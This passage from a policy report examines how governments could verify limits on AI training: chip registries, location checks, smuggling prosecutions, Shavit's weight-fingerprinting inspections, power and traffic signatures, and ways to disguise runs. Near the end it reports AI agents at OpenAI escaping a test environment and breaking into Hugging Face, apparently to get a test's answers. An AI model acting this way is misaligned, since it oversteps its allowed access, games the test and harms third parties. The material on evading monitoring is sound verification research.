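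The width of this range matters for some rules but not for others. At an H100's realistic speed, even the lowest figure would allow a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about eight days, and the highest would allow one in two days. On any plausible estimate, Horinger therefore has enough computing power to break a ban at that level, and an inspector would have reason to ask for access. But the estimate is far too loose to check a declared inventory. Satellite images also couldn't reveal a few thousand smuggled Nvidia chips inside, because the analysts inferred the type of chip from Huawei's sales rather than from the images. Cottier and Bye think the campus probably serves many customers for different purposes, and the images don't show whether the chips are being used for training.

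The uncertainty is greater still for China as a whole. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) note that published estimates of the country's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, which sells such data, counts more than 1,000 facilities with a total capacity of over 24 gigawatts, including a lot of ordinary computing.

### Registries, location checks and licences

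A chip registry would assign every advanced chip an identifier at the factory and record each time the chip is sold, moved or scrapped. An enforcer could then look up who should have a chip and check whether they do. Manufacturers would have to report the chips they make, and owners the chips they hold. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors check the manufacturers' figures by using a factory's floor area and number of lithography machines, which print the circuits, to work out the most chips it could have produced.

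The main gap in the registry is chips sold before it opens. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, chips from before the registry would make up about 40% of all the computing power ever sold after one year, and 16% after two. But the older chips would still exist, and a treaty that slowed chip production would keep their share high for much longer. MIRI, the research institute whose staff proposed the treaty with the 16-chip registration limit, therefore recommends in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) that states find and register a very large percentage of existing chips on the day an agreement starts.

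A chip's registry entry can be false, and a location check is one way to test it. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its circuits, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives a valid reply after five milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,500 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 750 kilometres and can't be in China. A slow reply proves much less, since a congested network also causes delay. The check requires a chip with a protected key, servers near where the chips are supposed to be, and an owner who keeps the chip connected. It fails if someone can tamper with the chip.

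Time-limited licences would limit the use of chips that nobody can find. A chip would work only while it held a valid licence, which its owner would have to renew periodically with the authority. If licences lasted 90 days, a smuggled chip would stop working within 90 days unless someone renewed its licence. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes a related mechanism that lets a chip exchange data at high speed only with a pre-approved group of other chips. Such controls would give whoever issues the licences great power over other countries' data centres, which could make buyers prefer chips without them.

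Today's chips don't have these functions. Rahman points out that manufacturers can't add them to chips already in use unless those chips already have the right firmware (the basic software built into a device). The functions would help with future chips, but the existing stock would remain outside the system for as long as it worked.

### Checks on cloud customers

A developer can rent chips from a cloud company instead of owning them. The cloud company knows how much capacity each customer uses and can ask who ultimately owns the customer's business. Banks have long had to make these "know your customer" checks. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without something similar, the US government can't know how China is using American chips or enforce its existing policies.

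Some checks of this kind are already law. Since January 2026, the United States has considered sales of certain chips to China, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming refusal. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists safeguards on customers and remote access among the conditions. Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* adds that exporters must give the government lists of intended remote users who are located in, or have parent companies in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. These lists help only if the cloud company knows its real customers. A cloud company that rents to a front company may honestly report the wrong customer, and a provider beyond the reach of the enforcing state may not check at all.

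### What American export controls have shown

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces the rules. They are the largest practical test so far of whether a government can keep track of AI chips.

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reviewed the Justice Department's prosecutions on 1 December 2026. The cases involve companies that appeared legitimate, transit points in Southeast Asia and relabelled goods. The records also describe an inspection involving 2,107 servers. Federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company and accused him of helping to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers to China (Law360, *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*). A broker has pleaded guilty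 to sending servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro to China (Tom's Hardware, *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*). The company's co-founder denies the charges. On 8 December the Justice Department unsealed an indictment alleging that a Chinese executive diverted Nvidia servers on behalf of the company Megaspeed (PBS News, *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips*, 2026).

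Even one such scheme could matter for a rule on training. Rahman puts the price of an H100 at $25,000, or about $41,000 as part of a server. At the server price, $300 million buys about 7,300 chips, which could perform 10^25 FLOP in about 40 days if the buyer gathered them in one place. A smuggler's customers may well pay more per chip, in which case the same money would buy fewer.

The prosecutions show that investigators can reconstruct a smuggling route afterwards, but they don't show how many shipments investigators missed. The enforcement agency also has limited funds. According to Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, its budget is a fraction of the value of the chips in four of the federal cases, which was hundreds of millions of dollars.

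Much of the trade may not have involved smuggling in the ordinary sense. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration. Quartz (2026) reports that this may have allowed Chinese companies to obtain leading Nvidia chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS said that companies with Chinese headquarters or parents had needed a licence all along. *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that a CBS News investigation found another route, in which some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States leased or resold chips to firms in Southeast Asia. The original purchase is then a domestic sale, which leaves no export record.

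Renting chips abroad also remained possible. The House of Representatives passed a bill against it, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but the government eventually acted by regulation. BIS described its new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to avoid the limits on physical shipments. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or passes on advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

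"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores 15,840, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At the realistic speed used earlier, that many chips would need just over a year to perform 10^25 FLOP. A Chinese customer that stayed within the limit at one site could still do useful work, but would struggle to train a leading model. Data centres that operate as a linked whole count together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing one large service between several buildings.

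The duty also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers later. Existing services have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now also need a licence, except for qualifying buyers with American headquarters. The main rule is too new to have produced any results. Because it depends on what an exporter knows, its effect will depend on how carefully companies question their customers and how often officials check the answers.

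### When training spreads over many small sites

The methods above work best on large buildings. Rahman, who works at MIRI, estimates that training at 10^25 FLOP would cost about three times as much spread over many small sites as in one place, so a determined developer could afford to keep each site below the registration limit. He rates six countermeasures by how well they would work against private groups and against states, and by the burden on everyone else.

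| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Limit on memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
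| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

These are one researcher's judgements, not measurements, but his reasons are mostly convincing. A registry is useful because splitting training across many sites wastes some of the computing power, so the developer needs more chips and has more to account for. The developer also needs more staff to install and maintain the equipment, and any of them could report it. Whistleblower programmes can start immediately, without new hardware, although a programme in one country has little influence on people who work for another country's government.

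The proposal on memory would change which clusters owners must register. The original treaty draft measured a cluster only by its processing speed. Rahman would also cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory attached to AI chips, the amount in 16 H100s. Ordinary research workstations would stay below this limit. In his model, an evader would need about five times as many sites to produce a model of the same quality, and a 10^25 FLOP run would cost roughly 50% more. MIRI's summary a month earlier had said the cost would nearly double.

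Bandwidth caps would seriously hinder private groups, but Rahman rejects them because the authorities would have to slow ordinary household connections far below today's speeds. He gives traffic monitoring the lowest rating because most internet traffic is encrypted, and its volume and routing reveal too little.

Rahman rates none of the six measures "high" against a state, but he believes that a combination of them, together with financial investigation and ordinary intelligence work, would make secret training detectable again. MIRI goes further and calls it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep such an operation secret. That is plausible for a company that has to buy hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips on an open market, but Rahman's ratings give less reason for confidence about a government that makes its own chips and can punish informants.

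The threat is also uncertain. The largest published run of this kind used only 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about one twentieth of the European threshold for systemic risk and half the threshold in MIRI's proposed ban. Rahman takes his efficiency figures from experiments on models with at most 16 billion parameters and extends them to models 10 to 300 times larger. He assumes that the developer has enough good training data and is willing to wait up to two years, though he finds that six months would suffice to cross the thresholds. But his model could also understate the threat, because it includes only published methods and methods may improve. He considers it a robust finding that such training can cross the existing thresholds, but the exact costs are much less certain, especially above 10^26 FLOP.

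### Signs that the accounts are incomplete

An enforcer with a registry can check whether the number of chips that factories have produced equals the number in registered hands, plus those in transit or in stock, plus those that owners have verifiably scrapped. If the second total is lower, chips are missing. A match is reassuring only if the accounts are very accurate. Cottier and Bye cite an estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. One percent of these would have the computing power of about 6,900 H100s, nearly as much as $300 million would buy at the price above.

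Clerical errors will explain some of the missing chips, and those errors should be scattered across many owners. Diversion is more likely if the missing chips went mostly to a few resellers, or to recently founded companies with no data centre of their own. It is also more likely if chips from one shipment stop responding to location checks within a few days of each other, or if their owners stop renewing licences without reporting a fault or a sale.

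Outside evidence can also contradict the registry. Imports may exceed what a country's declared data centres can hold, or a building may have far more cooling than its registered chips require. Satellite estimates of power are often wrong by tens of percent, so a small discrepancy means little, but a site with three times the necessary cooling is worth inspecting. If restricted chips are openly on sale in a country that should have none, and cost little more than elsewhere, the supply is probably plentiful.

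A finished model may be the clearest evidence of undisclosed chips. When a developer publishes a model's parameter count (N) and number of training tokens (D), anyone can estimate the training computation as 6ND and check whether the chips the developer is known to own or rent could have performed it in the time available. If they could not, the developer either had access to other chips or published misleading figures. An enforcer should also record how each smuggling case was discovered. If nearly all of them began with an insider's tip and hardly any with a discrepancy in the chip records, the records are not good enough to reveal smuggling that they should reveal.

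## Checking what a known data centre was used for

An inspector who has found a data centre and counted its chips still has to establish what they computed. Permitted and forbidden training can use identical hardware, so the evidence lies in the code, training data and weights. The party being inspected will not hand these over, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that governments may one day guard them as closely as the locations of nuclear weapons. The inspector therefore has to check claims about this material without reading it.

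Baker and colleagues divide the work into four checks. After a developer declares what it used its chips for, the verifier must confirm that the declaration is true, that the declared work follows the rule, that the declared chips did no other large job, and that the developer has no hidden chips elsewhere. A developer intent on cheating will target whichever check is easiest to defeat, so three strong checks help little if the fourth is weak.

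### Fingerprints, transcripts and samples

Most later proposals build on a scheme that Shavit published in 2023. It relies on the fact that a chip taking part in training holds a portion of the model's weights in its memory. Those numbers change at every step, and they depend on all the data and settings the run has used so far. A copy of them therefore works as a fingerprint of the run. The scheme has five steps:

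1. At random moments, software built into the chip pauses it and copies the weights in its memory to the developer's own storage. It also computes a hash, a short string of digits that would come out differently if anyone altered the copy. The hash stays on the chip or goes to a server the verifier trusts.
2. For every run, the developer keeps a training transcript, which consists of the code and settings, the training data in order, and full copies of the weights saved at intervals. The verifier receives only hashes of these.
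3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a registry. They check each chip's serial number, read its stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. For each hash, the developer has to produce the transcript of the run it came from. A computer that both sides trust repeats short segments of that run, starting from one saved copy of the weights and checking that it arrives close to the next. It also compares the result with the chip's fingerprint.
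5. The same computer tests the transcript against the rule, for example by adding up the computation, and reports only whether the developer passed.

The weights have to be copied at random moments because a developer who knew the schedule could put other weights in memory just before each copy. Repeating the training only has to give a close match to the original result, because small irregularities in hardware make the results of two runs differ even when the developer is honest.

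Chips could in principle report their hashes over the internet, and that might be enough to deter most companies. Shavit adds physical inspections because an owner with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its protections, though this would usually leave damage that an inspector could see. An owner that doesn't want inspectors inside its data centre could remove the storage drives and send the servers to a neutral site.

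### How many chips to inspect

A single fingerprint is enough to expose a forbidden run, so inspectors only need to examine enough chips to be likely to find one. In each inspection period they must sample at least s chips:

s = [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − (H ÷ aTC) × (1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] × (Tm ÷ T)

- p is the probability of detection the verifier wants.
- H is the size of the run in FLOP.
- a is the number of operations one chip can perform in a day.
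- T is the length of the run in days.
- C is the number of chips the developer owns.
- f is the average number of fingerprints each chip records per day.
- Tm is the length of an inspection period in days.

The run needs H ÷ aT chips, and dividing that number by C gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. The term 1 − e^(−f·Tm) is the chance that a participating chip recorded at least one fingerprint during the period. Multiplying these two chances gives q, the chance that one inspection finds evidence. If inspectors examine n chips, they miss the run with probability (1 − q)^n, and the formula gives the n that reduces this to 1 − p.

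A developer with 100,000 H100s might use some of them for a year-long run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold for systemic risk. If each chip runs at its full rated speed of 10^15 operations a second, or 8.64 × 10^19 a day, as Shavit assumes, the run occupies about 314 chips, or 0.314% of the total. At 0.1 fingerprints a day, each of those chips has a 95% chance of recording at least one in a 30-day period. The chance q that inspecting a random chip reveals the run is therefore about 0.00298. For a 90% chance of detection, inspectors need ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − 0.00298), or about 771 inspections over the year, which is 63 or 64 chips in each period.

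Finding a run of 10^26 FLOP among a million chips takes about 763 inspections. The run and the stock of chips are both roughly ten times as large as in the previous example, so the proportion of chips used in the run hardly changes. The number of inspections rises when the stock grows but the run does not. Finding the smaller run from the previous example among ten million chips would take about 77,000 inspections a year.

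The assumed chip speed is cautious because it means the developer needs very few chips. At the more realistic 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the run would occupy 785 of the 100,000 chips, and 308 inspections would be enough. A fingerprint from the first H operations does not prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped at the limit, so the guarantee covers only runs of at least 2H. The verifier can extend it to all runs of at least the legal limit by setting H to half that limit, which doubles the number of inspections to about 1,540.

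Shavit also checked whether a developer could make detection less likely by changing the number of chips and the length of the run. Using fewer chips for longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, even if the run takes 100 times as long, because inspectors get more rounds in which to find it. Spreading the same work over more chips raises the chance of detection.

### Would a few hundred inspectors be enough?

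Shavit estimated that a worldwide search for training runs of about 10^25 FLOP would need roughly 232 inspectors. The estimate assumes ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, which would require about 232,000 inspections a year. Each inspector would check 1,000 chips a year, or about four each working day. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

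Several of these assumptions are now dated. Ten million chips was more than five times the world's stock in 2022, but Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023. The number of inspections rises in proportion to the world's total computing power, so the same search would take 580 inspectors if that power reached two and a half times what Shavit assumed.

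More efficient training has a larger effect. If efficiency has tripled every year since 2023, a capability that needed 10^25 FLOP then needs a twenty-seventh as much now. Finding a run that small would take about 6,300 inspectors, even if the world had no more chips than Shavit assumed. That is a large agency, though many countries employ more tax inspectors. A verifier looking only for the very largest runs would still need only a small staff.

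Training has changed too. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes developers shifting from scaling up the computation that first trains a model to scaling up the computation that runs it. Some of that inference serves customers, and some is part of more complex training inside the company. Extra inference can make a model more capable without changing its weights, in which case there is no new fingerprint to find. Reinforcement learning does change the weights, but the model produces much of its own training data during the process, which weakens one of Shavit's main defences against forged transcripts.

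### What the scheme leaves unsolved

One defence against a false training history is to make the developer lodge a hash of its data and settings before training starts. At that point the developer can't know what weights the run will produce or when the chip will record them, so it can't prepare a false history that leads to the right fingerprint. The developer can't lodge a hash of data that the model generates during training, because that data doesn't exist yet.

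A forged transcript would defeat the whole scheme. The method of repeating short segments comes from "proof of learning", which researchers designed to settle disputes over who trained a model. Others soon found ways to fool the original version. Shavit's problem is harder, because the forger knows the run's real history and may be willing to use more computation on the forgery than the run itself took. Shavit left a provably secure method to future research. Until then, inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that a forger would not know whether a forgery would pass.

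*PoTS* (2025) presents a way to check individual training steps using up to 70% fewer resources than repeating the training in full. It is meant to let a supervisor find out whether a colleague has planted a hidden flaw in a model. A government with a large budget and control over every record is a much more capable opponent, so the result is little evidence of whether the method would catch a government cheating on a treaty.

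Chips already in use also make these checks harder, as they do location checks. Companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, and many lack the security features the scheme needs. Inspectors can't reliably detect runs small enough to be done on the unmonitored chips together. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, according to Baker and colleagues.

Even new chips may not be secure enough. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop defeated a certified Intel security module in 2020, and that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable features in 2024. An inspection can reveal that someone has opened or damaged a chip, but it is much less likely to reveal a weakness the manufacturer built in on purpose. This is a serious concern when a state checks a rival that designs its own chips. Shavit suggests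 publishing the design of the security components so both sides can examine them, and Baker and colleagues would also take apart randomly chosen chips to check whether they match the published design.

Confidentiality depends on the computer that both sides trust. The developer has to believe that it can't leak the weights, and the verifier has to believe that its results are correct. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier supply and run the machines while the developer controls everything that leaves the room, including the inspectors' storage devices. Nobody has yet built such a cluster for two rival powers. As a modest precedent, the UK AI Security Institute has run a pilot of confidential testing with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, in which hardware protections kept both the model and the test questions private.

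*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The verifier would record a time-stamped hash of all traffic in and out. If the verifier later had questions, the developer would have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. The verifier would no longer need to trust the chips, but it would have to be sure it had covered every connection.

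### Telling training from other work

AI chips are used to train models, run finished ones, simulate the climate and do other scientific work. Shavit found no straightforward way to tell which chips were being used for training, and concluded that some would have to be exempt from monitoring. Inspectors could then verify compliance only on the chips that the developer allowed them to monitor. But if an agreement forbids large training runs while permitting inference, inspectors may be able to tell the two apart by their physical differences, without reading any code.

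Training and inference use electricity differently. During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, usually about once a second, and their power consumption rises and falls with this cycle. Inference has no shared cycle because requests arrive and finish at different times. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter at the point where electricity enters a facility and wrote a program to track the cycle even when its frequency drifts. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data and wrongly flagged inference 1% of the time.

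A 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute reading would produce almost three false alarms a day at an innocent site, so inspectors would have to combine readings over longer periods. Kimpson and colleagues did this when they tested eight ways of disguising a run. The most effective one hid up to 73% of the five-minute windows, but the program still caught at least 87% of such runs within a day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small training experiments, the disguise also increased the computation needed for an equally good model by 93% to 267%. A state that badly wanted the model might accept this, but it would then have more computation to conceal.

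All the power data in the study is simulated. The method detects a regular cycle in power use, so it would also flag other work with a similar cycle. Kimpson and colleagues also describe a test by Rahman and Tajdari that used sensors built into the chips and identified training with 98.2% accuracy under ordinary conditions, but only 43% to 87% on the hardest disguised cases.

The other difference is in the traffic between machines. Copies of a model must constantly exchange updates during training, but copies answering customers don't need to communicate with each other. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate that a group of machines training DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, would exchange over 100 billion bytes per second, while a group of 72 chips answering questions with the same model would need about 1.4 million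 bytes per second. A cap between these figures would allow inference but make ordinary large-scale training impractically slow.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a cap on traffic between two connected machines with four chips in all. Training sent about one gigabyte a second between the machines, around 100,000 times as much as inference. A cap of one megabyte a second left room for text, image and video generation, although image generation peaked at 0.7 megabytes a second. A published training method that needs far less communication reduced total traffic a hundredfold, but the cap was still effective against it. Loading a model onto the chips at the start also exceeded the cap, so a working system would need an exception for it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say their prototype is unrealistic in various ways, and they expect better methods of distributed training to be the main threat to the approach.

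*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, includes limits of this kind. It would also let inspectors restrict the speed of chips or the precision of their arithmetic.

Governments that need to act quickly could unplug the fastest cables between racks of servers, cap the remaining traffic, erase the machines' memory at intervals, and recompute a sample of the outputs to confirm that the declared model produced them. In their present form, these measures would probably not slow training much. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, so controls that allow inference also allow much of the work of training. Recomputing outputs is also imprecise, because a model doesn't give exactly the same result every time. Current prototypes leave about 1% of the output unexplained, which is enough for a determined cheat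 to exploit.

Stricter versions might work for a while. Verifiers could account for more than 95% of all computation or memory use, erase memory every few minutes, or reduce the unexplained share of output below 0.01%. Any one of these measures would probably make training with today's methods impractical. Developers would then look for methods that work within the new restrictions, and finding them might take a year. That is a guess, and the time could be much shorter if AI systems do most of the research. But a year would be valuable if governments used it to install more durable controls.

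### Six approaches and their readiness

Some techniques, such as whistleblower programmes, could help with all four checks described at the start, but many cover only one or two. Baker and colleagues group more than 20 techniques into six approaches, each of which could in principle be enough on its own if states fully developed it.

| Approach | What it would give inspectors | Readiness | Main weakness |
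|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Early versions exist, but a state could probably defeat them | Design flaws are often impossible to repair after manufacture |
| Taps on connections between chips | Samples of traffic to compare with declared work | Needs research | The strongest versions require redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | An estimate of total work, to compare with declared work | Needs research, but can be added to existing chips | Small violations disappear in the margin of error |
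| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Could start soon | A violator may use a few loyal people |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Could start soon | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence work | Evidence gathered without consent | States already do it | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The approaches that rely on people are ready first. They are stronger than they may look, because a large project involves many potential informants. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini. These figures leave out many others who might notice something, such as builders and maintenance workers. But a secret project will need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the research.

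Baker and colleagues say states could "eventually" verify compliance, but they give no date, and much of the work is unfinished. Researchers have to solve the forgery problem, design taps and sensors, and build the trusted clusters. Expert attackers then have to try to break the results. Only after that would it make sense to manufacture devices in large numbers, possibly one for every AI chip in the world. When the report came out in July 2025, most of these problems had received little or no attention. The report mentions $4.1 million in grants in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025, which is tiny compared with the cost of one leading training run. The prototypes of 2026 are real progress, but only on the early steps.

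*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, MIRI's November 2024 catalogue of several dozen techniques, estimates how long they would take. It rates caps on traffic between machines, and registries in which data centres record everything their chips do, as highly feasible within a year. It rates re-running samples of declared work as moderately feasible, taking one to five years. It estimates that secure monitoring devices attached to chips would take two to five years.

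The catalogue's most useful point is that access can replace technology. Inspectors who are allowed to read the code don't need a sensor to work out what it does. A developer that won't allow constant access could let inspectors in briefly while the chips do approved work. The inspectors would record the normal pattern of power use and network traffic, then leave and watch for departures from it. They would have to return whenever the developer made major changes to its software.

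Another possibility is to make chips that can run models but can't train them. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of the catalogue notes a growing market for chips specialised in inference. But manufacturers designed these chips for efficiency, and a determined state might still find a way to train models on them. Inspectors could safely ignore a chip only if it were designed to be bad at training.

Inspectors have to combine evidence from different techniques to account for all the computation a site could have performed. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, which can perform about 10^25 FLOP in 30 days at a realistic speed. If inspectors can explain 90% of that, the remaining 10% could still supply 10^24 FLOP a month. That is enough to reach the threshold of the strictest proposed ban every month, while a secret run at the European threshold would take ten months. Even an honest operator's figures may not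 match, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. In the catalogue's example, a run that needs 10^25 FLOP on paper takes 1.5 × 10^25 in practice.

Some rules also require inspectors to test the finished model. They have to make sure the developer gives them the model it trained or sells, not a weaker one. Secure hardware could confirm that the weights are identical. But MIRI observes that AI capabilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them, so inspectors may not learn much from a pass, even on the right model.

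AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that inspectors who could question employees and examine equipment by hand would already make unapproved training extremely difficult to hide, as they do for violations in banks and nuclear power plants. This is persuasive when applied to companies in a country that wants to enforce the rule, because an inspector with a court order can demand the code and punish a false answer. Most of the hard technical problems in this section arise when the suspect is a government.

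### How much doubt governments accept

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar difficulty for decades. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or, if they run for longer in a different arrangement, for a bomb. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, the IAEA inspects civilian facilities to check that states don't use them to make weapons. Shavit points out that only nine countries have nuclear weapons, while 33 use nuclear power. The IAEA increasingly supplements its visits with round-the-clock surveillance, which would suit data centres. Under the START treaties, Russia also let its rival, the United States, inspect its missiles at random in return for assurance that the Americans were keeping to the same limits.

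The talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963 went less well. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so some suspicious tremors would need an on-site inspection. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, stresses that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty each government could live with, and that neither came from a technical expert. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

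Choosing p, the probability of detection in Shavit's formula, requires the same kind of judgement. In the example with 100,000 chips, 771 inspections a year give a 90% chance of catching the run. A 99% chance takes about 1,540, and 99.9% about 2,310. Those numbers are feasible, but a government still has to decide whether to accept one missed violation in ten or in a thousand. Opponents of an agreement can always point to the remaining risk. In the test-ban debate, opponents of the ban emphasised a real technique for muffling explosions and made the most favourable assumptions about how well it would work.

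More inspection would reduce the doubt, but it would also give a rival more chances to spy. According to Daley, a monitor that checks the size of a training run could also reveal how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power and which sites do military work. The inspected state may respond by restricting access. The other side then has less evidence and demands more access, which makes the inspected state more suspicious. Daley would design monitoring systems so that the inspected party can check what the systems collected, kept and passed on. He would also have experts from both sides test the equipment together before negotiating positions become fixed. One precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, though AI negotiators could hardly wait that long.

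The comparison with nuclear weapons also has limits. Some arms-control agreements rested partly on parity, since each side could destroy the other and a few extra warheads made little difference. Daley notes that a lead in AI might be lasting and decisive. A government that expected to win such a lead would have little reason to let others watch its progress, however good the monitoring was. The computation needed for a given AI capability also falls every year, whereas a bomb needs about as much enriched uranium today as it did decades ago.

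Timing may be the most important difference. Inspectors who discover that uranium is missing may still have time to act before anyone builds a bomb. Under Shavit's formula, inspectors would detect a run within 30 days of its end, when the developer already has a finished model and may have copied it many times. Daley says a system that works only at that point "provides information, not a warning". To catch runs earlier, Shavit proposes looking for runs at a fraction of the legal limit and inspecting continuously. Searching for runs a tenth as large would raise the number of inspections in the example from 771 to about 7,700, and would give inspectors a good chance of finding a forbidden run in time to stop it.

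## Supervising developers: information, proof and penalties

Officials who supervise a company in their own country can compel it to answer questions, but they have to know what to ask. The developer knows which models it has trained, which tests it ran and which results worried its staff. It also uses new models internally before releasing them, and outsiders may not know that these models exist.

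A break-in in July 2026 shows how much everyone else depends on the developer for information. AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) got out of a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to a test. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), they performed tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and called in the police. It could tell that an AI system was behind the break-in, but not whose system it was. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI identified the models as its own five days after Hugging Face published its report. Digital SME, an association of small European technology firms, points out that almost everything people know about the incident comes from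 the company responsible for it.

### From published promises to withdrawal from the market

The table lists regulators' tools from mildest to harshest and compares the EU AI Act with California's SB 53.

| Tool | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Signatories of a voluntary code send theirs to the AI Office | Large developers must publish one and follow it | The developer sets its own standard |
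| Incident report | "Without undue delay" | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The developer has to notice the incident |
| Request for information | Article 91 | No special power | Officials have to know what to ask |
| Access to the model | Article 92 | None | Testing takes skilled staff |
| Inspection of premises | Not in Articles 91 to 93 | None | Inspectors may see trade secrets |
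| Order to correct a fault | Article 93 | None | The order has to survive a court challenge |
| Fine | Article 101: 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | The breach may earn more than the fine costs |
| Withdrawal from the market | Article 93 | None | Customers suffer too, and internal use can continue |

A safety framework describes how a developer will test for catastrophic risks and what it will do if it finds them. Following one used to be voluntary, but under SB 53 a large developer that ignores its own framework breaks the law. The developer can still lower its standard if it publishes the change and gives a reason.

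Under Article 92, the European Commission can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. It can do this when it can't tell from the developer's documents whether the developer has complied, or when it wants to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole. Testing can include access to source code. Outside testers need to be competent and free of ties to the developer. The Commission has published a workshop report on both requirements, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

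Neither law puts officials inside the company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done this since 1978, with full-time resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests the same for AI developers under a treaty. A resident inspector can notice an undeclared project, whereas an official in Brussels who requests information by letter has to suspect the project exists before asking about it.

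### Europe's powers and the first requests

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office now does so. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, stresses that the powers apply to any company that offers general-purpose models in the EU, wherever it is based. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger, so the €15 million figure matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

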